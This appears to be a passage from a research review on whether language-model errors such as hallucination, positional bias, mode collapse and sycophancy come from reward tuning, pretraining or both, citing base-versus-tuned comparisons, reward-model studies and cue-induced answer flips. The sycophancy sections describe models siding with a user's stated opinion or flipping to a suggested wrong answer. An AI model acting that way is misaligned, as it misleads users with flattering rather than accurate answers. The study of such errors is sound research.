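The jump from 0.24 to 0.67 is what we'd expect if the reward encouraged the bias, although the two DaVinci versions may have differed in other ways. The comparison with base models is less reliable because the researchers scored base models by which listed answer the model gave the highest probability, but scored tuned models by the text they wrote. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because a model that doesn't understand the task and picks at random will show no difference between the two prompts.

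The two studies are compatible if the base model determines the pattern of biases and tuning determines their strength. But that explanation weakens the pretraining view somewhat. Before tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 on belief bias and T5 scored −0.03, so neither base model showed the bias that its tuned versions later showed. The tuned versions seem to have inherited a way of responding to tuning from pretraining, rather than the bias itself.

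### Facts that appear only once

Another mathematical argument for the pretraining view doesn't depend on any tuning experiment. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved an early version of the lower bound on birthday errors in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The bound applies to any arbitrary fact that a model can't work out from a rule.

The proof starts with an estimate devised by Alan Turing: if you sample facts at random, the share that has appeared exactly once so far is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays appear only once. Then about 20% of further statements from the same source would give birthdays that aren't in the text. A calibrated model therefore gives roughly 20% of its probability to birthdays that were not in its training text. For each of these people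 there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, and the model has no information to distinguish them, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know." With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2 ÷ w − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the data, w is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If s = 20%, w = 364 and N = 100 million, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, so a model with δ = 0 gives a wrong date at least 18% of the time. With only a million examples, the bound falls to about 8%. Some calibrated model provably errs no more than about 20% of the time in the first case, so with enough data the bound is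 nearly exact.

A model can avoid errors if δ, the bound's miscalibration term, is large. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated because the training text usually gives a date. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Tuning could teach a model to abstain, though this would make it somewhat less calibrated. So the bound explains why false statements arise in pretraining, but not why they persist after tuning. Grading that gives no credit for abstaining could explain that.

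Kalai and Vempala point out that the bound also doesn't apply to errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in facts that appear many times in the training data, such as the titles of published articles. Invented references must therefore have another cause, perhaps a model's limited capacity to store so many titles.

The bound also doesn't predict that false answers will be wrong in the same direction. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. The systematic error is that the model gave a date at all, since the dates themselves were scattered. A calibrated base model could give wrong dates like these while assigning each one a probability below 1%, so the bound is better at explaining false statements than excessive confidence in them.

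### Errors that lean toward common text

Pretraining also teaches a model which strings of text are common, and this does push errors in one direction. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, looked for this effect in tasks where only one answer is right. One was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. They describe decoding with Bayes' rule:

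probability of answer given input ∝ probability of input given answer × probability of answer

In a cipher, only one answer fits the input, so how common that answer is in text shouldn't matter. But a model's estimate of the fit is imprecise, so how common the answer is can still affect the result. For example, GPT-4 decoded "their names were chanted for security reasons" with "changed" in place of "chanted." If a model estimates that the coded message fits the "chanted" sentence ten times better, but the "changed" sentence is fifty times more common in text, the model will favor the wrong answer by 5 to 1.

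It was also far more accurate when the right answer was a probable sentence. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was probable and 53% of the time when it was improbable. When swapping each article with the word before it, its accuracy was 83% for probable answers and 2% for improbable ones.

The frequency of the task mattered too. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages that used a shift of 1, 3 or 13, the three most common shifts online. It decoded fewer than 3% of those that used any other shift, even though a person who can shift letters by 13 places can also shift them by 12.

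It's hard to see how a reward could have caused this, since no rater would prefer a wrongly decoded message because it was more ordinary English. But McCoy and colleagues did not compare base and tuned models. GPT-4 had been tuned, and they set aside the effects of tuning, reasoning that pretraining is much longer. Their evidence is how closely the errors match what text prediction should produce.

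### Does reasoning training remove these errors?

Reasoning models provide a further test, because their developers train them with rewards for solving problems rather than for predicting text. If an error persists after this training, it is unlikely to be a superficial habit. Some errors, such as miscounting letters, can go away. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in each of ten attempts, probably because it receives words as multi-letter tokens. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells out the word and correctly counts one D.

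The bias toward common text is more persistent. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of their tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. GPT-4's ranged from 13% to 51%, as reported in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). The reasoning model was much more accurate, but the gap between probable and improbable answers didn't shrink.

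The effect of task frequency shrank in o1, which did about equally well on common and rare versions of a task in the original tests. The difference came back when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when all the words to be sorted began with the letter i, o1 did better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also wrote far more reasoning to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, although it was almost perfect at both.

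McCoy and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model may favor lines of reasoning that end in a plausible answer. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes behavior that fits this. DeepSeek-R1 correctly decoded a message made of random words, but repeatedly questioned its answer because it did "not make sense in English."

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested more recent models, though newer ones have since replaced them. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that could fit either of two similar scientists, except for one fact that ruled one of them out. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. Each model chose between the two names, first with little reasoning and then with more.

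| Model | Errors with little or no reasoning | Errors with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.2% |

Reasoning helped two models a lot but barely helped the other two. Gemini's error rate may be low partly because it helped write the questions. Ignorance doesn't explain all the errors. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 separately about the two facts relevant to each error it had made with more reasoning, it answered correctly in 53% of cases.

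Hu and colleagues argue that frequent associations in pretraining text override the decisive fact. Their data count against the simplest version of this idea, that models just prefer famous names. If that were true, models should err more often when the wrong scientist is the more famous one, but every model erred less often in those cases. They suggest that the models follow more specific associations, such as a scientist's link to a particular award. They couldn't check how common those associations were in the training data, so frequency remains a plausible but undemonstrated cause.

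### Position effects from the attention mask

Some tendencies may come from a model's architecture and so exist before any training. Language models often use information at the beginning or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. Part of the reason may be the causal mask, a rule that lets each token draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that this rule favors early tokens, and does so more strongly in deeper networks.

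For example, suppose a sequence has three tokens, and in every layer each token takes an equal average of itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the last token draws equally on all three, but the second token now contains some of the first. The last token averages over these mixtures in the next layer, so after two layers its information comes 61% from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself. After three layers, the first token's share is 79%.

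Real models also have residual connections, which carry each token's own information past every layer. If half of each token's information takes this route, the shares after two layers become 32%, 24% and 44%. The middle token now has the least influence, which matches the pattern seen in practice.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived this U-shape for deep networks and checked it on an untrained Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, by measuring how much a small change at each position would affect the final output. Positions at the two ends had far more influence than those in the middle, and the pretrained model kept the same overall shape. Rewards can't have caused a pattern that exists in random weights. But this kind of influence isn't the same as accuracy, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that training could never overcome the pattern. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias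 in Transformers* (2026) supports the general account with trained models. Its predictions, which also allow for how models encode position, closely matched the measured influence of tokens in 30 combinations of models and datasets.

Training data also affects position bias. When Wu and colleagues trained small networks on a task where the relevant item was equally likely to be anywhere, the networks still favored early positions. The full U-shape appeared only when the training data put the relevant item first or last. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) found a mild preference for early text in encoder models, which normally have no causal mask, so the mask can't be the only source of that preference.

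Tests of whether reasoning removes position effects have given mixed results. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models performed more evenly than other models when the answer could be in any of several documents. But *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that asking small tuned models to explain their reasoning often strengthened their preference for certain positions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63. That study changed only the prompt, so it provides little evidence about models trained to reason.

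The order of options still affects more capable models. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between a research design and a copy with a deliberate flaw, and often picked the sound design in one order but not in the other. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the clearest effects, even though it had usually identified the flaw in the pairs where it chose correctly in only one order. Several models also reported less confidence when the sound design came second, even when they chose it in both orders. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that most models' picks from very long lists clustered near the front, and a test with reversed numbering suggested that the options' order mattered more than their labels.

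A preference for the first of two options and a failure to use the middle of a long document may have different causes. The causal mask could contribute to both, but tuning could also have taught models to favor whichever option comes first.

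## The case that rewards and pretraining act together

Asking whether an error comes from the reward or from pretraining assumes that the two are separate, and often they aren't. Developers build reward models out of pretrained language models. Tuning reweights the responses that a starting model already gives, so it carries that model's habits along. Raters also seem to like typical text, which is the text that pretraining made most probable. (The influence can run the other way too, because newer pretraining data contain text that tuned models wrote.)

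Much of the evidence comes from mode collapse, an error in which a model's outputs lose variety. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city. The error is systematic because answers to many prompts shift in the same direction, toward whichever answer was already most probable.

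### Reward models start out as language models

Developers usually make a reward model by taking a language model, replacing the part that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single score, and training the result on raters' comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the original model remains after this process.

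Some of the same researchers had already given ten leading reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer. One developer had trained two of these models on the same preference data, one from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favored variants of "Freedom". Across all ten, the choice of base model explained 27% of the variance in how differently the reward models ranked tokens.

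The 2026 study tested the same ten reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, with more prompts. It used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into agency (individual goals, such as freedom and success) and communion (relationships, such as love and family). The models scored these words as answers to 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. For the worst thing, both differences reversed, so the models weren't just scoring certain words higher regardless of the prompt.

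The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. They were also relative, since both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

The split was already there before any reward training. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 of the nouns, and found the same pattern in both the pretrained and the tuned versions. They also worked backward from the formula for the ideal end point of tuning. If we treat Llama as the result of tuning Gemma, the reward that would have produced it is, up to a constant,

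implied reward ∝ ln(Llama's probability ÷ Gemma's probability)

The researchers weighted each token's score by the average of the two models' probabilities for it, so that tokens neither model would ever output didn't dominate the ranking. In all 21 pairings of tuned Llama and Gemma models, "Freedom" scored above "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

Next, they trained their own reward models from the tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed only during the first third of training. With a second dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. The gap shrank as the number grew, and it had mostly closed at roughly 100,000. But a reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after that many. Another team's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward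 models differed strikingly even after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team's method was designed to preserve the language model's original abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

This is good evidence that reward models inherit preferences from their base models, because only the starting model differed in the researchers' own training runs. But those runs, like the cross-tuning experiment, used LoRA, which may have limited how much the preference data could change the models. Also, preferring "love" to "freedom" isn't an error, and nobody has shown that reward models inherit a preference for confident wording in the same way. Such inheritance still seems likely enough to complicate reward-model probes. If a probe shows that a reward model prefers a distorted answer, the preference may have come from the raters or from the base model.

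### A perfect reward still keeps the starting model's lean

Suppose that a reward model captured raters' preferences exactly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that tuning would still not reproduce those preferences, because the penalty for moving away from the starting model brings that model's own preferences back in. Combining the Bradley–Terry formula with the one for the end point of tuning gives

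tuned odds = starting odds × (rater odds)^β

Say 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and β is 1.

| Starting model's share for A | Tuned model's share for A |
|---|---|
| 50% | 70% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 20% | 37% |
| 1% | 2% |

The tuned model matches the raters only if it started evenly split. If it started by giving the more popular answer 20% of the time, it still gives the less popular one most of the time, even with a perfect reward. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the starting model is so lopsided that one of the two preferences practically disappears. They also prove that switching to another penalty from the same general family doesn't remove the problem.

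More optimization pressure doesn't restore the balance. At β = 10, a model that started at 50% would give answer A more than 99.9% of the time, and one that started at 1% would give it 98% of the time. The starting model's lean no longer matters much, but neither do the preferences of the 30% of raters who chose B. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that the reward, the starting model, and the type and strength of the penalty together determine the distribution that training aims for. Under common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal rewards for all correct answers, that target distribution puts most of its probability on a few answers. Training can therefore reduce variety even when it works as intended.

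Xiao and colleagues tested how strongly starting models favor one response over another by drawing pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting model's relative probability for one of the two was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect this is partly due to length, because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens. If each token has a probability of 50%, a response that is 20 tokens longer is about a million times less probable. The measurement may therefore reflect length more than opinions, and it doesn't show how often a minority view disappears.

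Matching raters' preferences isn't always the right goal. If 30% of raters prefer a false answer to a factual question, a model that matched them would give that answer 30% of the time. Preference collapse is a fault mainly on questions with several legitimate answers.

### Raters prefer typical text

Even when responses are equally good, raters may favor the more familiar one. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to find easily read text more truthful. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting preference for conventional text typicality bias. They use a base model's probabilities to measure how typical a response is, and write the reward as

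reward = true quality + α × ln(base probability)

where α is the strength of the preference. Now put this reward into the tuning formula, new probability ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward). The typicality term becomes exp(αβ × ln(base probability)), which is the base probability raised to the power αβ. Multiplying it by the base probability already in the formula gives

new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × true quality)

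For responses of equal quality, the last factor cancels, and the exponent alone determines their relative probabilities. An exponent above 1 makes probable responses more probable, much as lowering the temperature does. In terms of the covariance result, typical responses earn higher rewards, so tuning makes the model's responses more typical.

Suppose the base model splits 60/40 between two equally good jokes, and α is 0.5. At β = 1, the exponent is 1.5 and the split becomes about 65/35. At β = 10, the exponent is 6 and the split becomes about 92/8. The split would stay at 60/40 if raters had no preference for typical text, and a base model that started at 50/50 would stay there whatever the exponent. The shift from 60/40 to 92/8 therefore requires both an uneven split in the base model and a reward for typicality, so it makes no sense to name only one of them as the cause.

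To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated both correctness and overall helpfulness. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness rating. The estimate was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B's base model and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5's, both clearly above zero.

These figures support the direction of the effect better than its size. The researchers fitted α to the log probability per token, but the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. For a response of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the per-token average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. Even at β = 10, the exponent would be only 1.06, which has about the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.95. The full effect would apply only to answers of about one token. The researchers also matched the pairs on correctness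 but not on clarity or style, so raters may have preferred some typical responses because they were better written.

### Which stage removes the variety

Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the variety of poems by Tulu-3 70B, a model with published versions from each training stage, by scoring how much the poems differed in meaning. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 10.8% after preference tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO). Each stage roughly halved the score. SFT involves no raters, so typicality bias can account for at most the second drop.

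Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of diversity in more detail. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, from summaries to stories, and measured how much 16 responses to the same prompt differed in meaning. The versions come from three lines: Think models, which reason before they answer; Instruct models, which answer directly; and RL-Zero models, which go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each stage.

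| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came at SFT, where it trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions from only two other models. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model, whose variety had already fallen to 38%, rather than from the base model. Training on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources raised variety to 62%, and DPO then removed almost all of that gain. Measured against the base model, SFT still accounts for the larger share of Instruct's loss, but the drop during Instruct's own training came at DPO.

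Karouzos and colleagues conclude that where variety disappears depends on the training data as well as the method. The comparison can't fully separate the two, because the lines also differ in their starting points and their DPO data.

The RL-Zero result seems to be only partial evidence against rewards as the cause of lost variety, because most of the 15 tasks had little to do with what those models were rewarded for. The RL-Zero models' stories were as varied as the base model's, but a judge model rated them better only about half the time, so the training probably hadn't changed their storytelling much. But on grade-school mathematics, where correct answers can be checked and rewarded automatically, RLVR in the Instruct line removed variety equal to 37% of the base model's.

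Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers, which base models produce in many different forms. When the researchers compared only correct responses, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of instruction following, but only 38% on a set of programming problems. The judge also preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

They also tested whether the reasoning format was narrowing Think's answers by making the models answer without reasoning first. Accuracy fell on the harder tasks, but variety barely changed, so the loss of variety seems to come from the weights rather than the reasoning format.

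### Small samples and narrow examples

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) offer a rival explanation that involves neither rewards nor a bias from pretraining. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, they argue that fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to reduce variety, and that a model can lose variety just because it learned from too few examples. They measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divide the model's figure by the figure for people. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do.

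Small samples can raise this ratio even if the errors have no direction. Suppose people split 50/50 on a survey question, so two people give the same answer half the time. One model learns a 70/30 split from a small sample, and another learns 30/70. On average the models are right, but each model's own answers match 58% of the time. Skobelev and colleagues write the expected gap between model and people as

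gap = variance + bias² + 2 × (overlap of the bias with people's answers)

The variance is how much the learned probabilities differ between training runs, and the bias is how far their average is from people's. The first two terms can only reduce variety. The last term can be negative, for example if the model starts out spreading its probability too evenly, and it can then outweigh the others. The gap provably can't exceed the square root of the divergence between people's answers and the model's, so it must vanish as the model learns the true proportions.

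They tested this by fine-tuning four small tuned models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before the fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to the human level. Fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples brought all four within 10% of human variety on all three surveys, though smaller datasets made Qwen3.5-2B worse, with a ratio of up to 2.22. On programming problems, two of the models began with too much variety and two with too little, and fine-tuning moved all four toward the human level.

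So a model that has lost variety can regain it by plain imitation. But this doesn't show that small samples caused the loss. Think, for example, lost most of its variety while learning from 2.3 million examples. Skobelev and colleagues themselves treat sampling error as an addition to the effects of preference tuning, and they expect those effects to persist however much preference data developers collect.

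Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found the opposite effect of data size, with the model's stories becoming less varied as they used more SFT examples. The two results are consistent if SFT moves a model toward the variety of its examples. Thousands of survey respondents disagree with one another, while a typical instruction dataset covers a narrow range of topics and plots, so fitting that dataset more closely reduces variety. This may also explain why larger tuned models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families had less variety than smaller ones, although larger base models had more.

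Preference tuning can then enlarge a bias that SFT introduced. If SFT turns a 60/40 split into 80/20, raising those odds to the power of 1.5 makes the split about 89/11.

### What repair each account implies

If reward models inherit preferences from the language models they are built on, developers can collect more comparisons or build the reward model on a different language model. Christian and colleagues also suggest more care with pretraining data. Switching base models only replaces one set of preferences with another, so developers would need to know what those preferences are.

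If the fault lies in the penalty that ties tuning to the starting model, the remedy is to change the training objective. Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for variety, which makes the ideal model match the raters exactly. Their first version produced mostly nonsense with OPT-1.3B, because it also encouraged variety among meaningless responses. They then limited the bonus to responses that are reasonably probable under the starting model, so the method still relies on pretraining to separate sensible responses from meaningless ones. Compared with ordinary tuning, this lowered their measure of mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

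*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proposes an objective meant to cover all high-reward answers, and GX-Chen and colleagues report that it improved both variety and performance. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each answer's reward by that answer's current probability. If two answers have the same original reward but one is ten times rarer, the rarer one then receives ten times as much when it appears. Under this change, the ideal model gives answers probabilities in proportion to their original rewards.

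If typicality bias has led tuning only to sharpen the base model's probabilities, a different prompt may bring back the lost variety without more training. Verbalized sampling means prompting the model for, say, five jokes together with their probabilities. In creative writing this raised variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. With this method, Tulu-3 after DPO showed about two thirds of the base model's variety, compared with 24% under ordinary prompting. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at inference time can't solve the problem alone, but they tested turning off reasoning, not asking for several answers.

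Some of the benefit comes simply from asking for a list. People rated the variety of pairs of outputs from 1 to 4:

| Task | One at a time | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the effect came from the list, while for poems and stories the probabilities mattered more. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, also got their most varied answers by asking for all the answers in one prompt.

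Under the sampling-error account, the remedy is more examples from the people whose variety the model should match. To address narrow SFT data, Springer and colleagues label pretraining documents with their topics and other features, so that the model learns to write a label before the text. During SFT, they train the model on the responses but not on the labels, so it keeps its original range of topics. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this method recovered about 85% of the lost variety in stories, but it requires changing pretraining.

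Banayeeanzade and colleagues give reasons to doubt the simpler fix of raising the temperature. In 14 models, they found sensible next tokens mixed with senseless ones far down the ranking. A higher temperature therefore brings in nonsense along with the missing alternatives, and a cutoff that removes the nonsense removes good options too. These losses multiply over a response. If a cutoff keeps 90% of the good continuations at each of 20 steps, only 12% of the good responses remain reachable. They studied the models' final probabilities, so their result doesn't show which stage of training produced them.

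### What the three views predict

The table gives the predictions of each view in its pure form. Errors that a model copied from SFT examples fit none of the columns, so a fair test has to check the model before and after SFT.

| Test | Reward causes the error | Pretraining causes the error | They act together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare base and tuned models | The error is rare in the base model and common after reward training | The error is about equally strong in both | The base model leans the same way, but less |
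| Score paired responses with a reward model | It prefers the distorted response | It has no consistent preference | It prefers the distorted response, perhaps because of its own base model |
| Read and change internal activations | Reward training creates the signal behind the error | The signal already drives the base model's answers | The signal exists in the base model, and tuning gives it more influence |
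| Reward both responses equally and retrain | The error nearly disappears | The error stays the same | The error falls to the starting model's level |
| Tune two base models with the same reward | Both develop the same error | Each keeps its own errors | Both shift the same way, by different amounts |

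## What comparisons of base and tuned models can show

The most common of these tests is to give the same prompts to a base model and its tuned version. This is easy to do because developers of open models often publish both versions. Researchers have used the test to study sycophancy since 2022, but they still disagree about the result, largely because a base model's behavior depends heavily on how they prompt it.

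### The dispute of 2022 and 2023

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, gave Anthropic's models a short biography of a user who stated an opinion, then asked a question with two possible answers, one of which matched that opinion. Larger models chose the matching answer much more often. The amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made little difference, and large models sided with the user even without any RLHF. The researchers suggested that models learn this tendency from internet text, where people with similar views often talk to each other, and that RLHF fails to remove it.

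A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist then ran one of the question sets on OpenAI's models and found almost no sycophancy in the base models (recounted in Yao, Parihar and colleagues, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, 2026). Two base models gave the user's side an average probability of about 54%, where 50% would mean no sycophancy, and larger base models were no more sycophantic. Two tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, clearly favored the user's side. Text-davinci-002 had instruction tuning but no RLHF.

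The two studies used different statistics, but this doesn't seem to explain their conflicting results. Perez and colleagues counted how often the user's answer was the more probable one, while nostalgebraist averaged its probability. A model that gives the user's answer a 55% probability on every question would score 100% on the first measure and 55% on the second. But nostalgebraist tried both measures, as well as Anthropic's exact wording, and the results barely changed.

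Readers next asked whether Anthropic's "zero RLHF" models were plain base models. Anthropic had sometimes prepared models for RLHF by training them to behave as if they had just read fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. A model prepared this way could have learned to agree with users before any RLHF. Perez replied that the paper's models had not gone through this step.

So the disagreement probably came from differences between the models themselves. Wei and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in Google's larger PaLM base models, and instruction tuning without any reward increased it. Only some base models are sycophantic, and an increase after tuning does not necessarily come from a reward.

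### Five families and seven misleading cues

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, ran the comparison on five families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. There were seven kinds of cue:

- the user suggests an answer ("I think the answer is C")
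- an irrelevant but plausible-sounding argument for an answer
- a true but irrelevant fact that points toward an answer
- worked examples with wrong answers
- worked examples in which a meaningless feature, a question ending in "squares", goes with one answer
- worked examples that judge a decision by how it turned out
- a fake earlier turn in which the assistant has already given an answer

The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. A model "flipped" if it answered correctly without the cue but gave the wrong answer the cue suggested when the cue was present. It "resisted" if it answered correctly both times. The flip rates below are the number of flips divided by the total number of flips and resistances.

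| Family | Flips, base | Flips, tuned | Base flips ÷ tuned flips | Flip rate, base | Flip rate, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 5,953 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 5,222 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 5,626 | 1.7% | 6.6% | 50% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | 7,146 | 3.9% | 7.6% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | 3,677 | 152% | 54% | 24% |

Gupta and colleagues emphasize that in four families, the base model flipped 0.2% to 3.9% as many answers as the tuned model. These figures exaggerate the difference, because the base models initially got fewer questions right and so had fewer chances to flip. Mistral's base model flipped 1.7% as many answers as its tuned version, but it had 1,437 usable questions to the tuned version's 11,290, so its flip rate was about 13% of the tuned version's. The gap in rates is still large in all four families, but in Qwen, which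 is not one of the four, the base model flipped more often.

A base model might encode a cue without acting on it, so Gupta and colleagues also examined activations. Training a probe requires examples of both outcomes, but most base models rarely flipped, so the researchers used the tuned model's labels. They ran the prompts on which the tuned model had flipped or resisted through the base model, then tested whether a probe could distinguish the two groups using the base model's activations.

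Such a probe could succeed just because the tuned model flips on harder questions. As a control, the researchers removed the cues and repeated the test. If the probe does no better with the cue than without it, it is detecting something about the question rather than the cue. The table gives the chance that a probe scores a random flipped prompt above a random resisted one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. The table omits Qwen.

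| Cue | Tuned model, with cue | Base model, with cue | Base model, cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Five other cues, average | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The base models' activations carried a clear signal only when the user suggested an answer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that tuning largely creates the susceptibility. But the prompts in both groups contained a cue, so the probe could not tell the groups apart if a base model registered every cue equally strongly. The test therefore shows only that base activations rarely predict *which* cues will mislead the tuned model.

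In the steering test, as the tuned models answered, the researchers subtracted the direction that separates flipped prompts from resisted ones. This corrected 7% to 20% of the flips and kept at least 90% of the resisted answers right. Subtracting a random direction at the same strength corrected fewer than 5%. The direction therefore influences the tuned models' answers, though most flips remained. The test can't show where the direction came from. The researchers steered only one base model, Qwen's, because the others had too few flips to correct.

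### Two studies that seem to disagree

The cross-tuning study concluded that pretraining is the main influence on a model's biases, while Gupta and colleagues concluded that tuning is. Both can be right, because Gupta and colleagues measured the amount of error and the cross-tuning study measured its pattern. Itzhak and colleagues' own two studies can both be right in much the same way.

Suppose one base model changes its answer 1% of the time when the user suggests an answer and 3% of the time after a fake earlier turn, while for another base model the rates are 3% and 1%. If the same tuning multiplies every rate by 20, the first model's rates become 20% and 60%, and the second's become 60% and 20%. Tuning has then produced nearly all the errors, but you could still tell which base model each tuned model came from by comparing its two rates.

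Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after all tuning, whereas Itzhak and colleagues swapped only the data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so neither study isolates the reward. In OLMo 2, whose developers published a version from each stage, Gupta and colleagues found that the flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT, before any preference tuning, so most of the effect they attribute to "alignment tuning" in that model arose without a reward. (These rates also count questions on which the model moved to a third answer, so the base figure is lower than in the table.)

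### Base models that cannot take the test

A low flip rate is evidence that a model resists the cue only if its answers depend on the questions. Suppose a base model answers "A" to every four-option question. It will be right about a quarter of the time, and it will count as perfectly resistant by Gupta and colleagues' definitions because the cue never changes its answer.

The counts suggest that something like this happened. Llama's base model had only a quarter as many usable questions as its tuned version. On the questions with examples about how decisions turned out, the base models of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all flipped zero times and resisted 81 times. Four different models are unlikely to know exactly the same number of answers, but they would get identical counts if they all answered every question with the same letter.

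When the cue was a misleading argument, base models rarely produced a usable letter. OLMo's base model had no usable questions, Llama's had 41, and Gemma's had 66. Gemma's base model flipped on 26 of those 66, or 39%, not far from the 47% of its tuned version. The sample is small, but this was the only cue on which Gemma's base model flipped often.

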